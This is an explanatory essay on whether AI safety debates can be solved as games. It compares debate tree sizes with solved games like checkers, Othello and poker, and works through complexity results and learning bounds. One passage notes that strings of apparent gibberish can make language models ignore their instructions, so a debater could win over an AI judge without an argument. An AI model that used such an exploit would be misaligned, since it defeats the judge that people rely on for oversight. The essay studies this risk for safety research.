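| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Hidden moves, with perfect recall | n, though it can generate the tree from the rules | One pass through the tree per round; rounds grow at most with (information sets)² × actions / ε² | A few numbers per action at each information set | 2,046 running regrets, plus the averages |

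## How large is the game tree of a debate in text?

The debaters in the ten-word debate had two words to choose from, which gave 2¹⁰ transcripts. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of V tokens. It has V options for the first token, V options for the second after each of those, and so on, so a debate of L tokens has

V × V × … × V = V^L

transcripts. Each one is a leaf of the game tree and needs a verdict from the judge. If V is 100,000 and L is 1,000, which is about 750 words for both debaters together, the tree has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ leaves.

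This count doesn't depend on who writes which tokens. If the debaters can stop early, the shorter transcripts add only 0.001% in total. Reasoning that nobody else sees doesn't add to the count, because it is part of how a debater picks a move. But the tree covers only one question. A different question has different verdicts, so the calculation has to start again.

The number of pure strategies is far larger. If Alice writes one statement of 500 tokens and Bob writes one reply of 500 tokens, Bob has 10²⁵⁰⁰ to the power of 10²⁵⁰⁰ pure strategies. Methods that avoid listing them still have to deal with the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ leaves.

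### How much faster computers help

Imagine an AI judge that delivers a billion verdicts a second. It would get through every three-token debate in 12 days, and every four-token debate in about 3,200 years. In general, a computer that can handle C leaves can solve a debate of

L = log C / log V

tokens. With V = 100,000, the logarithm of V to base 10 is 5, so a computer a billion times faster adds 9/5 = 1.8 tokens. A single extra token takes 100,000 times as much computing, or almost 17 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the longest solvable debate would grow by one token every 33 years. And if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had delivered a billion verdicts a second since the Big Bang, they would by now have finished the debates of 21 tokens, which is about one sentence.

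The round numbers don't overstate the problem. GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, had 50,257 tokens, and the one OpenAI released with GPT-4o in 2024 has about 200,000. A 1,000-token debate has about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible transcripts with the smaller vocabulary and 10⁵³⁰¹ with the larger. The length of the debate matters more than the vocabulary. If each debater writes 150 words in each of three rounds, the debate is 900 words long, or about 1,200 tokens, and the larger vocabulary allows about 10⁶³⁶¹ transcripts. At 500 words each per round, it allows about 10²¹²⁰⁴.

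### Most of those transcripts are nonsense

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no debater would write, so perhaps the count should exclude them. Entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the model's next token is, gives an estimate of how many remain. It is 0 if the model always picks the same token, 1 if it picks between two equally likely tokens, and about 16.6 if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely. If the entropy averages h bits per token, nearly all the transcripts the model writes come from a set of about 2^(hL), each with a probability of roughly 2^(−hL).

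At 1 bit per token, a 1,000-token debate has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible transcripts, or 10³⁰¹. Excluding implausible transcripts cuts the exponent by 94% and makes faster hardware more useful, since a billionfold speed-up extends the longest searchable debate by 30 tokens instead of 1.8. But 10³⁰¹ transcripts are still far too many to search.

The figure of 1 bit per token is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the model, the topic and the sampling settings. It would have to be very low to change the conclusion. Even at 0.1 bits per token, there would be about 10³⁰ plausible transcripts. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to solve that board game. A debate with as few plausible transcripts as that search had positions would contain only about 60 bits of choice in total.

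Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a similar formula in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They treat a whole response as one move, so there are N = 2ⁿ possible moves, where n is the length of the response and can be in the hundreds or thousands. They conclude that it is infeasible to list the moves or to run an algorithm whose work in each round grows in proportion to N.

### Why an equilibrium has to answer implausible moves

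Entropy measures how much a particular model's transcripts vary, not how large the game tree is. If someone turns off the model's randomness, it writes the same transcript every time and its entropy falls to zero, but the tree stays the same size.

If Alice's equilibrium strategy is to guarantee her a 0.4 probability of winning, it must do so against every reply Bob could give, however odd. A proof of that guarantee can leave out Alice's bad moves, because she doesn't have to make them, but it must cover all of Bob's. Proving that Bob can hold her to 0.4 takes a second argument, with a reply to every move Alice could make.

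This matters because silly moves may sometimes win when the judge is an AI. Researchers have found strings of apparent gibberish that make language models ignore their instructions, and a debater who found one that worked on the judge could win without an argument. A human judge is harder to attack this way, but "implausible" only means that some current model rarely writes the move, which is also true of a good argument that nobody has thought of yet.

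Board games provide cleaner examples. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that solves small Go boards. To save time, it can skip moves that rarely help the side whose win it is trying to prove, such as filling one's own eye (an empty point that helps keep a group of stones alive). On one version of a board with a single row of twelve points, the program couldn't prove a win for either side until it considered those moves, and then it proved one for Black. In one such proof, Black fills its own eye on move 31 and loses three stones on the next move. The sacrifice changes which positions can recur later, and Black needs it to win.

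Takizawa had a related problem with Othello. Many of the calculations were for positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, and some took a long time, possibly because the software was bad at evaluating positions that rarely come up in real games. Takizawa concluded that one cannot claim to have solved the game if one skips positions that seem lopsided, whatever the threshold for lopsidedness.

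Because developers control both debaters, they could legitimately make implausible moves illegal, for instance by limiting both debaters to tokens to which a reference model assigns high probability. This would create a smaller game, but its equilibrium's guarantees would apply only against opponents who obey the same limit. At 1 bit per token, the smaller game still has about 10³⁰¹ transcripts.

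### What the published sizes of games measure

People have solved some games that look enormous, but some published sizes count histories of moves and others count positions. Each node in a game tree is a complete history of the moves so far, while a position is only what is on the board, so many histories can lead to the same position. In Othello, a player has about 10 legal moves at a time and a game lasts about 58 moves, which gives about 10⁵⁸ possible games, but there are only about 10²⁸ positions.

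Card games also have information sets. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts 3.162 × 10¹⁷ game states in two-player limit Texas hold'em, about a third of the figure that Zinkevich and colleagues had used, but only 3.194 × 10¹⁴ information sets. In the last round of betting, each information set contains 990 states, one for every pair of cards the opponent could hold. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same, where this makes no strategic difference, reduces the number of information sets to 1.38 × 10¹³.

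A public debate gets neither of these reductions automatically. Each transcript is its own information set, and because the judge reads the whole transcript, different transcripts are different positions. Go is more like this under the superko rule, which forbids players from recreating any earlier board, so the legal moves depend on all the earlier boards. According to Kharma and Schintke, an older program solved the 4×4 board in 3.3 seconds under a simpler rule but needed 1.1 hours under a version of superko.

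"Solved" also has three meanings, which *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) defines. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone knows the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. For example, the first player wins at Hex with perfect play, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that works from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives the result from every position that can arise. Kovařík and Carey's symmetric debate is already solved in the weakest sense, since its value is always zero, but training requires a strategy for playing it.

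The table below compares tree sizes. Its third column gives the length of a text debate with the same number of leaves, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The checkers figure is a rough estimate, the chess figure is Claude Shannon's from 1950, and John Tromp counted the Go positions in 2016.

| Game | Tree | Equivalent text debate | Positions or information sets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
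| Limit hold'em, two players | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 tokens | 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets | Nearly solved (2015) |
| Checkers | 10⁴² | 8.5 tokens | 5 × 10²⁰ positions | Weakly solved (2007): a draw |
| Othello | 10⁵⁸ | 12 tokens | 10²⁸ positions | Weakly solved (2023): a draw |
| Chess | 10¹²⁰ | 24 tokens | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions | Only played well |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | 6 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 33 tokens | 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets | Only played well |
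| Go, 19×19 | 10³⁶⁰ | 72 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions | Only played well |
| Stratego | 10⁵³⁵ | 107 tokens | Not comparable | Only played well |
| Text debate | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 tokens | One information set per unfinished transcript | |

Researchers solved checkers and Othello without visiting the whole game tree. Schaeffer and colleagues worked on checkers from 1989 to 2007, with a break of several years. They built a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in the database, which took about 10¹⁴ computations. Like Takizawa, they merged positions and pruned branches. Takizawa's search covered about 10¹⁸ positions in Othello, which has 10⁵⁸ possible courses of play. If someone could shrink the exponent of a text debate in the same proportion, 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ would become roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰.

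Solutions are also specific to the exact rules. On a 4×7 Go board, Black captures everything and wins by 28 points under the simpler rule, but Kharma and Schintke show that superko cuts the margin to 12. Replacing the judge in a debate could change the solution far more.

### What it cost to solve hold'em

Limit hold'em has fewer states than checkers has positions, but it was solved eight years later because each player's cards are hidden from the other. Bowling, Burch and colleagues used the CFR+ algorithm, which had to go through the entire game in every iteration (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017, an extended version of their 2015 paper).

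Memory was the first obstacle. Storing a strategy and a running regret for every action at 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets would have taken 262 terabytes, even at four bytes per number. The researchers rounded the numbers and compressed them by a factor of about 13 to bring the total down to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They ran 1,579 rounds of about an hour each, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing.

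The resulting strategy is approximate. A perfect opponent could win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand from it. Bowling and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.001 by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a mistake. Below that threshold, even that many hands would not reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one, so they call the game "essentially weakly solved". The solution also proves that the dealer has an advantage of between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand.

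According to Johanson, ordinary CFR needs 16 bytes of memory for each action at each information set. If hidden information made CFR necessary in a text debate, a debate three tokens long would need at least 16,000 terabytes, and one four tokens long would need at least 1.6 billion terabytes.

### Games that programs only play well

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, shows how quickly a game tree grows when players have more options. In the version the Annual Computer Poker Competition used in 2009, players started with 200 times the big blind and had up to 400 bet sizes, and the game had 1.4 × 10⁵¹ states. In 2010 the organisers kept that ratio but made the stakes 50 times larger in dollars. Players could bet any whole number of dollars, so they now had up to 20,000 bet sizes, and the game grew to 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states. Johanson calculates that running CFR on it would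 take 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory, where one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

The two versions are almost the same game, and Johanson sees little benefit in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when a player has $20,000. Text contains far more near-duplicates, because a debater can word the same argument in a huge number of ways. The 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ figure therefore measures the work for a method that treats every wording as a separate move, and the underlying dispute may be much simpler.

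Programs can play games of this size very well without solving them. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with about 10⁶⁶ possible arrangements, whereas a hold'em player has about 10³ possible pairs of cards. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that a program trained through self-play won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. In September 2026, Zewe reported in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that a newer program had beaten top-ranked players by a large margin. Gabriele Farina, the senior researcher on that project, said that techniques developed for poker could not scale to Stratego.

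Chess and Go programs have been superhuman for years, yet *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists both games as unsolved. The largest Go boards that Kharma and Schintke solved have 30 points, while a full board has 361. Takizawa thinks chess may be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

If the largest solvable game grew by the same factor as it did in poker from 2005 to 2015, the longest solvable text debate would grow by only 1.3 tokens. In that decade, the largest poker game that anyone had solved went from 3.94 million information sets to 13.8 trillion, a factor of 3.5 million. Koller and Pfeffer wrote in 1997 that researchers were unlikely ever to solve full-scale poker, but Bowling and colleagues did it 18 years later.

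## Could a better algorithm avoid the exponential cost?

Poker researchers exceeded Koller and Pfeffer's forecast partly by finding better algorithms, so perhaps a better algorithm exists for text debates too. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions about algorithms, and some of the answers bear directly on how fast a computer can solve a game.

### Faster methods for the same enormous input

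In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians had known how to solve linear programs in weakly polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. In weakly polynomial time, the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of constraints, variables, and bits needed to write down the data. Rewriting the same constraints with longer numbers could therefore make the ellipsoid method need more operations, as well as more work for each one. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of constraints and variables.

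In the linear program for a debate, the data are mostly the judge's verdicts, and a winning probability to three decimal places takes about ten bits. The new algorithm therefore removes a dependence on the length of numbers that were already short. It still depends on the number of constraints and variables, which is about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a debate of 1,000 tokens.

OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges always connects any two corners of the region that the simplex method moves through. Because the conjecture is false, no version of simplex that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every input. Huiberts expects little practical effect. Real implementations use tricks such as slightly perturbing the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a method of this kind runs in polynomial time. The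 smallest counterexample also seems to have about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, far more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists another result from the same week, a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, play moves around a network of positions. Alice chooses the next step at some positions, Bob chooses at others, and chance determines it at the rest. The network can contain loops, so play may return to an earlier position, and backward induction has no last move to start from. That made these games much harder to solve than game trees. But a public debate with a length limit has no loops, because every token makes the transcript longer. Backward induction already solves it in time proportional to the number of positions, and an algorithm that is polynomial in the same number can't do much better.

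The third result is about multiplying matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI found a method that takes about n^2.25. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) lists a separate re-run of OpenAI's computer-checked result that the exponent is 2.25. Faster multiplication matters for games because much of the work in barrier methods is solving systems of linear equations, which is about as hard as multiplying matrices.

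Suppose a solver has to do this once for a debate with n = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Lowering the cost from n³ to n^2.25 reduces the number of operations from 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 10¹¹²⁵⁰. That is a speed-up by a factor of 10³⁷⁵⁰, and the calculation is still impossible. If an algorithm takes n^k operations, a computer that can perform C of them can solve a debate of

L = log C / (k log V)

tokens. With V = 100,000 and 10³⁰ operations, that is 2 tokens for k = 3 and 2.7 tokens for k = 2.25. Backward induction has k = 1 and gets to 6.

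A better algorithm can't reduce k much below 1. It could skip some leaves, as the checkers and Othello programs did, but to prove that Alice can always win, it must find a winning reply to everything Bob might write. If Bob writes half of a 1,000-token debate, he has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of tokens, and each leads to a different transcript. An algorithm that can only submit transcripts to the judge and read the verdicts has to check all 10²⁵⁰⁰ transcripts, even if it finds each of Alice's best replies on the first try. To do better, it would have to use information about how the judge works.

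### Starting from the judge instead of the tree

In practice, we would give a computer a succinct description of the game rather than a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ verdicts. A succinct description is a short program or set of rules that defines the game without listing its tree. For a debate, it consists of the judge's program and the length limit, which fit on a few disks even if the judge is a large neural network. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the size of this description could be useful, if one exists.

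Backward induction on a 1,000-token debate would have to go through 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ transcripts, but it needs little memory. If it follows one line of argument at a time, it uses only around 12 kilobytes, plus whatever the judge needs. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues proved a converse. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. They illustrate this with the question of how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice states a total, along with how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The judge checks that her two numbers add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points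 to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 1,000 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Bob cannot win if Alice starts with the true total, because she can answer truthfully throughout. If she starts with any other total, Bob can trace the error to a single number and win. Her optimal opening statement is therefore the answer to the question. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, or about 10¹⁵⁰ steps here.

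The same halving trick works for every problem in PSPACE. Take a program that uses m bits of memory. Its memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if the program ever finishes, it does so within 2ᵐ steps (counting its place in the code as part of the memory). Alice claims that the program ends by printing "yes". The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice writes out the contents of the memory at the halfway point.
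2. Bob chooses the first or second half of the run, whichever he thinks contains a false step.
3. Alice writes out the memory at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After m rounds, one step remains. The judge checks whether the program would really go from the first state to the second.

If Alice's claim is true, she wins by copying out the real run. If it is false, at least one half of every disputed stretch contains a mistake, and Bob wins by choosing a half that does. Alice writes m bits in each of m rounds, or m² bits in total. With m = 1,000, a debate of about a million bits determines the outcome of a run that could last 10³⁰¹ steps.

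Suppose someone invented a fast algorithm that could solve any debate, given the judge's program. To answer a hard question in PSPACE, they could write a judge that checks a single step, run the algorithm on it, and see which side wins. So a polynomial-time algorithm for solving all public debates exists only if every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time (P = PSPACE), which few computer scientists believe.

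Irving and colleagues' theorem means that a judge with limited time can supervise answers to extremely hard questions. But this supervision is valuable only because the game is hard to solve. If optimal play were always easy to compute, debate could answer only the questions in P, and an ordinary program could answer those without a debate. The researchers call the theorem an analogy and don't expect any tractable machine learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE.

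Shortening a debate doesn't necessarily make it easy to solve. If Alice makes one long statement and the judge decides immediately, finding a winning statement is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that wins against every possible reply, and deciding whether one exists is a problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Each extra statement adds a level, and the problem reaches PSPACE when the number of statements can grow with the size of the question. If P equaled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and debates with any fixed number of statements could be solved in polynomial time. Debates with a growing number of statements might still be hard.

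### How much of this hardness is proved?

Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, and the best evidence from recent theory is modest. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that any program that runs for t steps on a standard kind of computer can be rewritten to use no more than about √(t log t) memory. It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to n require nearly n² steps. Williams calls this "a little progress" on P versus PSPACE. To separate the two classes, theorists would have to rule out every polynomial running time, including n³ and n¹⁰⁰. According to *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* in Communications of the ACM, lowering the memory requirement from roughly t^0.5 to t^ε for every ε above zero would be enough.

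AI hasn't settled the question either. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls this the year's most important result in the field so far, but says the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

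Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives P ≠ NP a probability of 96%. Because PSPACE contains NP, P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE. Anyone who accepts Aaronson's figure should therefore be at least 96% confident that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every public debate.

Until recently, many researchers would have gone further and attached a specific running time to this kind of hardness by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions, each about three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. It is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic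 followed with its own. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

up to a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers any input that could fit in a computer. The result also doesn't extend to NP problems in general. Rewriting a travelling-salesman problem as 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the saving disappears. So the refutation doesn't speed up debates. It does leave lower bounds derived from the hypothesis without proofs, although many of them may still be true.

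The remaining assumption, that P ≠ PSPACE, rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It is consistent with an algorithm that takes L^(log₂ L) steps for a debate of L tokens, which is only about 10³⁰ steps at L = 1,000. Nobody has found such an algorithm. But the figure of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ comes from counting leaves, and nobody has proved that every algorithm that can read the judge's program needs close to that many steps.

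When moves are hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact value of every debate, even if P equals NP. Suppose Alice and Bob each write one long statement without seeing the other's, and a short program computes the payoff. In 1995, Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor showed that computing the exact value of such games is EXP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Theorists had already proved that some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Longer debates with private information are at least as hard, since they include this case. If the players have perfect recall, exponential time is also enough, because the sequence form gives a linear program of exponential size. However, the 1995 result is about exact values, and training only needs an approximate solution. Lance Fortnow and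 colleagues observed in 2005 that, for the game with one statement each, approximating the value to within a constant factor takes only polynomial memory, so the 1995 proof does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for that approximation.

### Learning from played debates

A debater in training learns by playing debates and adjusting to the verdicts, not by analyzing the judge's program. So even with unlimited computing power, we can ask how many debates it must play to get close to an equilibrium.

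Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, study this setting. The players don't know the rules of chance or the payoffs. After each game, a player sees only its own information sets, moves and rewards. If Alice has X information sets with A moves at each, and Bob has Y with B moves at each, then any algorithm needs on the order of

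(XA + YB) / ε²

games to find an ε-equilibrium in the worst case. Bai and colleagues also give two algorithms that come close to this minimum, one of them a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. The best earlier guarantee was roughly (X²A + Y²B)/ε². Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, prove a similar lower bound for algorithms that only have to succeed with high probability. If the number of available moves can differ between information sets, their bound is larger by a factor of H, the length of the game.

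An example with slot machines explains these formulas. A gambler faces K identical-looking machines, one of which pays out 60% of the time, while the rest pay out 50% of the time. Telling 60% from 50% takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 plays per machine, so finding the better machine takes about 100 × K plays in total. In general, it takes about K/ε² plays, where ε is the size of the better machine's advantage.

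Fiegel and colleagues turn this into a game with many moves. A player makes H choices in a row, with A options each time, and only then gets a reward, which depends on the entire sequence. Each of the A^H sequences works like a separate slot machine, because the results of one carry no information about the others. The equivalent in a debate is a judge who picks the winner by tossing a fair coin, but favours Alice slightly if she writes one particular string of tokens. She gains nothing from getting only the first two tokens right.

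Take A = 100,000, H = 3 and ε = 0.1. There are 10¹⁵ possible strings, so learning to play this game takes on the order of

(10⁵)³ / 0.1² = 10¹⁷

debates, each only three tokens long. At a billion debates a second, that is a little over three years. Listing every three-token debate once at that speed took 12 days. Learning takes about a hundred times longer because a single verdict from an unpredictable judge reveals so little. For 1,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 10⁵⁰⁰² debates.

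Alice's difficulty in this example is finding the one rewarded string among 10¹⁵. She would have the same problem if Bob's moves had no effect, or if she had no opponent, so the difficulty does not come from strategy or deception.

The newer algorithms greatly reduced the number of debates required. Alice has about 10¹⁰ information sets in the three-token game, one for each string of up to two tokens that she might have written so far. The older guarantee would therefore have required around 10²⁷ debates, and the newer ones require around 10¹⁷, ignoring some smaller factors. That is close to the minimum possible without assuming something about the judge.

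### Arbitrary judges and real ones

Each bound in this section shows that every algorithm fails for *some* judge. The PSPACE result uses a judge who checks the steps of an arbitrary program, and the learning bounds use a judge with a secret password. These results don't imply that debates are hard to solve with the judges people actually have in mind.

Alice needs far fewer debates if the password game is changed so that each of her three tokens adds its own fixed amount to her probability of winning, whatever the other two are. She then has 3 × 100,000 unknown amounts to estimate, instead of 10¹⁵ strings to test. To get within 0.1 of the best total, she needs to know each amount to within roughly 0.03, which takes around 900 trials per token. Every debate tests one token in each of the three places, so about 90 million debates are enough. That is roughly a billionth of what the original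 game required, although the vocabulary, length and number of leaves are the same.

Human judges are much closer to this example than to the password, although no sensible judge scores tokens separately, since "not" can reverse a whole sentence. They give similar verdicts to two wordings of the same argument, and a strong opening usually helps even if the ending is weak. A debater who learns that judges dislike evasive answers in debates about medicine can use that in debates about law, whereas the lower bounds treat every game as new. Self-play programs became superhuman at Go after far fewer than 10³⁶⁰ games, which would have been impossible if good moves in one position had revealed nothing about good moves in another.

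Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Programs already solve many large 3-SAT problems from industry, although they lack a good guarantee. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) even says that, apart from code-breaking, people are running out of practical problems that would still need P = NP. Fiegel and colleagues also found that four of the learning algorithms performed about equally well in experiments, despite their different guarantees.

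Some debates are still hard to solve with an ordinary judge. In the debate about primes, the judge only has to add numbers and test one of them for primality, which a patient person with a computer could do. The difficulty comes from the question, so it remains with any judge competent enough to follow the argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate whether the first player wins at Go. They play a game, and the judge counts the score. An algorithm that quickly found optimal play in every debate before such a judge would also have to quickly find optimal play in Go, on boards of any size. People can pose more hard problems as debates when the judge is better at checking long chains of reasoning.

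So whether a better algorithm can help depends on the question as well as the judge. A few dozen considerations may decide a dispute about where to go on vacation, and a debater could plausibly learn to find the good ones. When the answer to a question comes from an enormous calculation, a debater may never find the optimal opening, and if both debaters miss it, either could win. Debate is meant to work on questions that people can't answer unaided, which include both kinds.

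If some string of gibberish can win over an AI judge, that string also works much like the password. Debaters that learn from ordinary arguments may never find it, so their training can look finished when they have missed a winning move. To guarantee that debaters come close to equilibrium after a feasible number of debates, researchers would need to state a property that rules out hidden passwords, as the additive scoring rule does, and show that the judge has it.

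## Would a model that finds the best reply remove the problem?

When the judge has a hidden password, Alice has to search for the one string that wins. Suppose a model could do the searching for her. She gives it a probability for each speech Bob might make, and it instantly returns the speech that gives her the best chance of winning. Computer scientists call such an assumed subroutine a best-response oracle. It would find the password in a single call. Chen and colleagues, who study debate in these terms, consider oracles a natural way to represent access to an AI agent.

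But a best reply can be a poor strategy. In the debate with two arguments and two rebuttals, Alice always has a best reply that uses a single argument, whatever Bob does. Using only one argument guarantees her a winning probability of at most 0.4, while the right mixture guarantees about 0.58. To reach an equilibrium, she has to combine the oracle's answers into a mixed strategy, and the computation required depends on how many answers she needs.

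In the simplest case, Alice and Bob each write one speech of 1,000 tokens without seeing the other's. A pure strategy is then a speech, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each debater has N = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ pure strategies.

### Why a few million rounds might be enough

Multiplicative weights is a rule for learning from repeated play. Alice starts by giving every speech a weight of 1, and she picks speeches with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, she multiplies the weight of every speech by e^(η × payoff). The payoff is the probability that this speech would have beaten what Bob just said, and η is a small constant called the learning rate. Suppose Bob prepares rebuttal 1 in the two-argument debate. Argument 1 then wins with probability 0.2, and argument 2 wins with probability 0.8. With η = 0.5, the weights become 1.11 and 1.49, so Alice's probability of using argument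 2 rises from 50% to 57%.

Because the weights grow exponentially, a good speech can overtake a huge number of bad ones fairly quickly. Suppose one speech earns ε more per round than all the others, and set η = ε. Each round, its weight grows by a factor of e^(ε²) relative to each of the others. After

ln N / ε²

rounds, it weighs as much as all the others put together. Up to a small constant factor, this is also how long the method takes to reach an ε-equilibrium when both players use it. For N = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, ln N is about 11,500, so with ε = 0.05 the debaters need about 4.6 million rounds. Since ln N = L × ln V, speeches twice as long take only twice as many rounds.

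A near-equilibrium can also be compact. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game has near-equilibria in which each player picks at random from a list of pure strategies whose length is on the order of ln N / ε². For a zero-sum game, we can prove this by drawing k speeches at random from Alice's exact equilibrium strategy and letting her choose among them with equal probability. Against any particular speech of Bob's, the probability that her expected payoff falls more than ε below the value of the game is at most e^(−2kε²). Bob has N speeches, so the probability that the list fails against at least one of them is at most N × e^(−2kε²). This drops below 1 once k exceeds ln N / (2ε²), so some list of that length must work against everything Bob could write. In this debate, the list would contain 2.3 million speeches and take up about five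 gigabytes.

Drawing the list this way requires the equilibrium strategy that Alice is trying to find. Multiplicative weights doesn't, but it changes the weights of all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ speeches in every round. Alice doesn't need to store the weights, because she can recompute any one of them from a list of Bob's past speeches. But to pick speeches with the right probabilities, she needs to know each weight's share of the total, which is a sum of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ terms. Hazan and Koren (2015) describe this trade-off in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*. The regret of multiplicative weights grows only with the logarithm of N, but its computing time grows in proportion to N.

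Other methods need far fewer rounds. Researchers count rounds in matrix-vector products. One product gives the expected payoff of each of Alice's speeches against Bob's current mixed strategy, and another does the same for Bob. Multiplicative weights needs on the order of 1/ε² products, while methods that Arkadi Nemirovski and Yurii Nesterov developed two decades ago need 1/ε. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) reduced this to 1/ε^(8/9). *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) reduced it to 1/ε^(2/3), which nearly matches a lower bound for deterministic algorithms. *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (Wu and Fang, 2026) then proved that randomised algorithms can't improve the exponent either. An AI system did nearly all of the research for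 that proof.

At ε = 0.05, these expressions fall from 400 to 20, 14 and 7, ignoring factors that depend on ln N. But in this debate each product is a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ numbers. Karmarkar and colleagues point out that their method doesn't immediately reduce running time, even for games that fit in a computer's memory.

### What a best-response oracle saves

Hazan and Koren asked how much computing time an algorithm could save by using two kinds of oracle. A value oracle takes one speech from each side and returns the payoff. A best-response oracle takes a list of the opponent's speeches, with a probability for each, and returns a speech that does best against that mixture. Each call takes one unit of time, however hard the question is. The algorithm still has to write out the list, so introducing a million new speeches takes at least a million steps.

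With these oracles, Hazan and Koren find an ε-equilibrium in a total time of about

√N / ε²,

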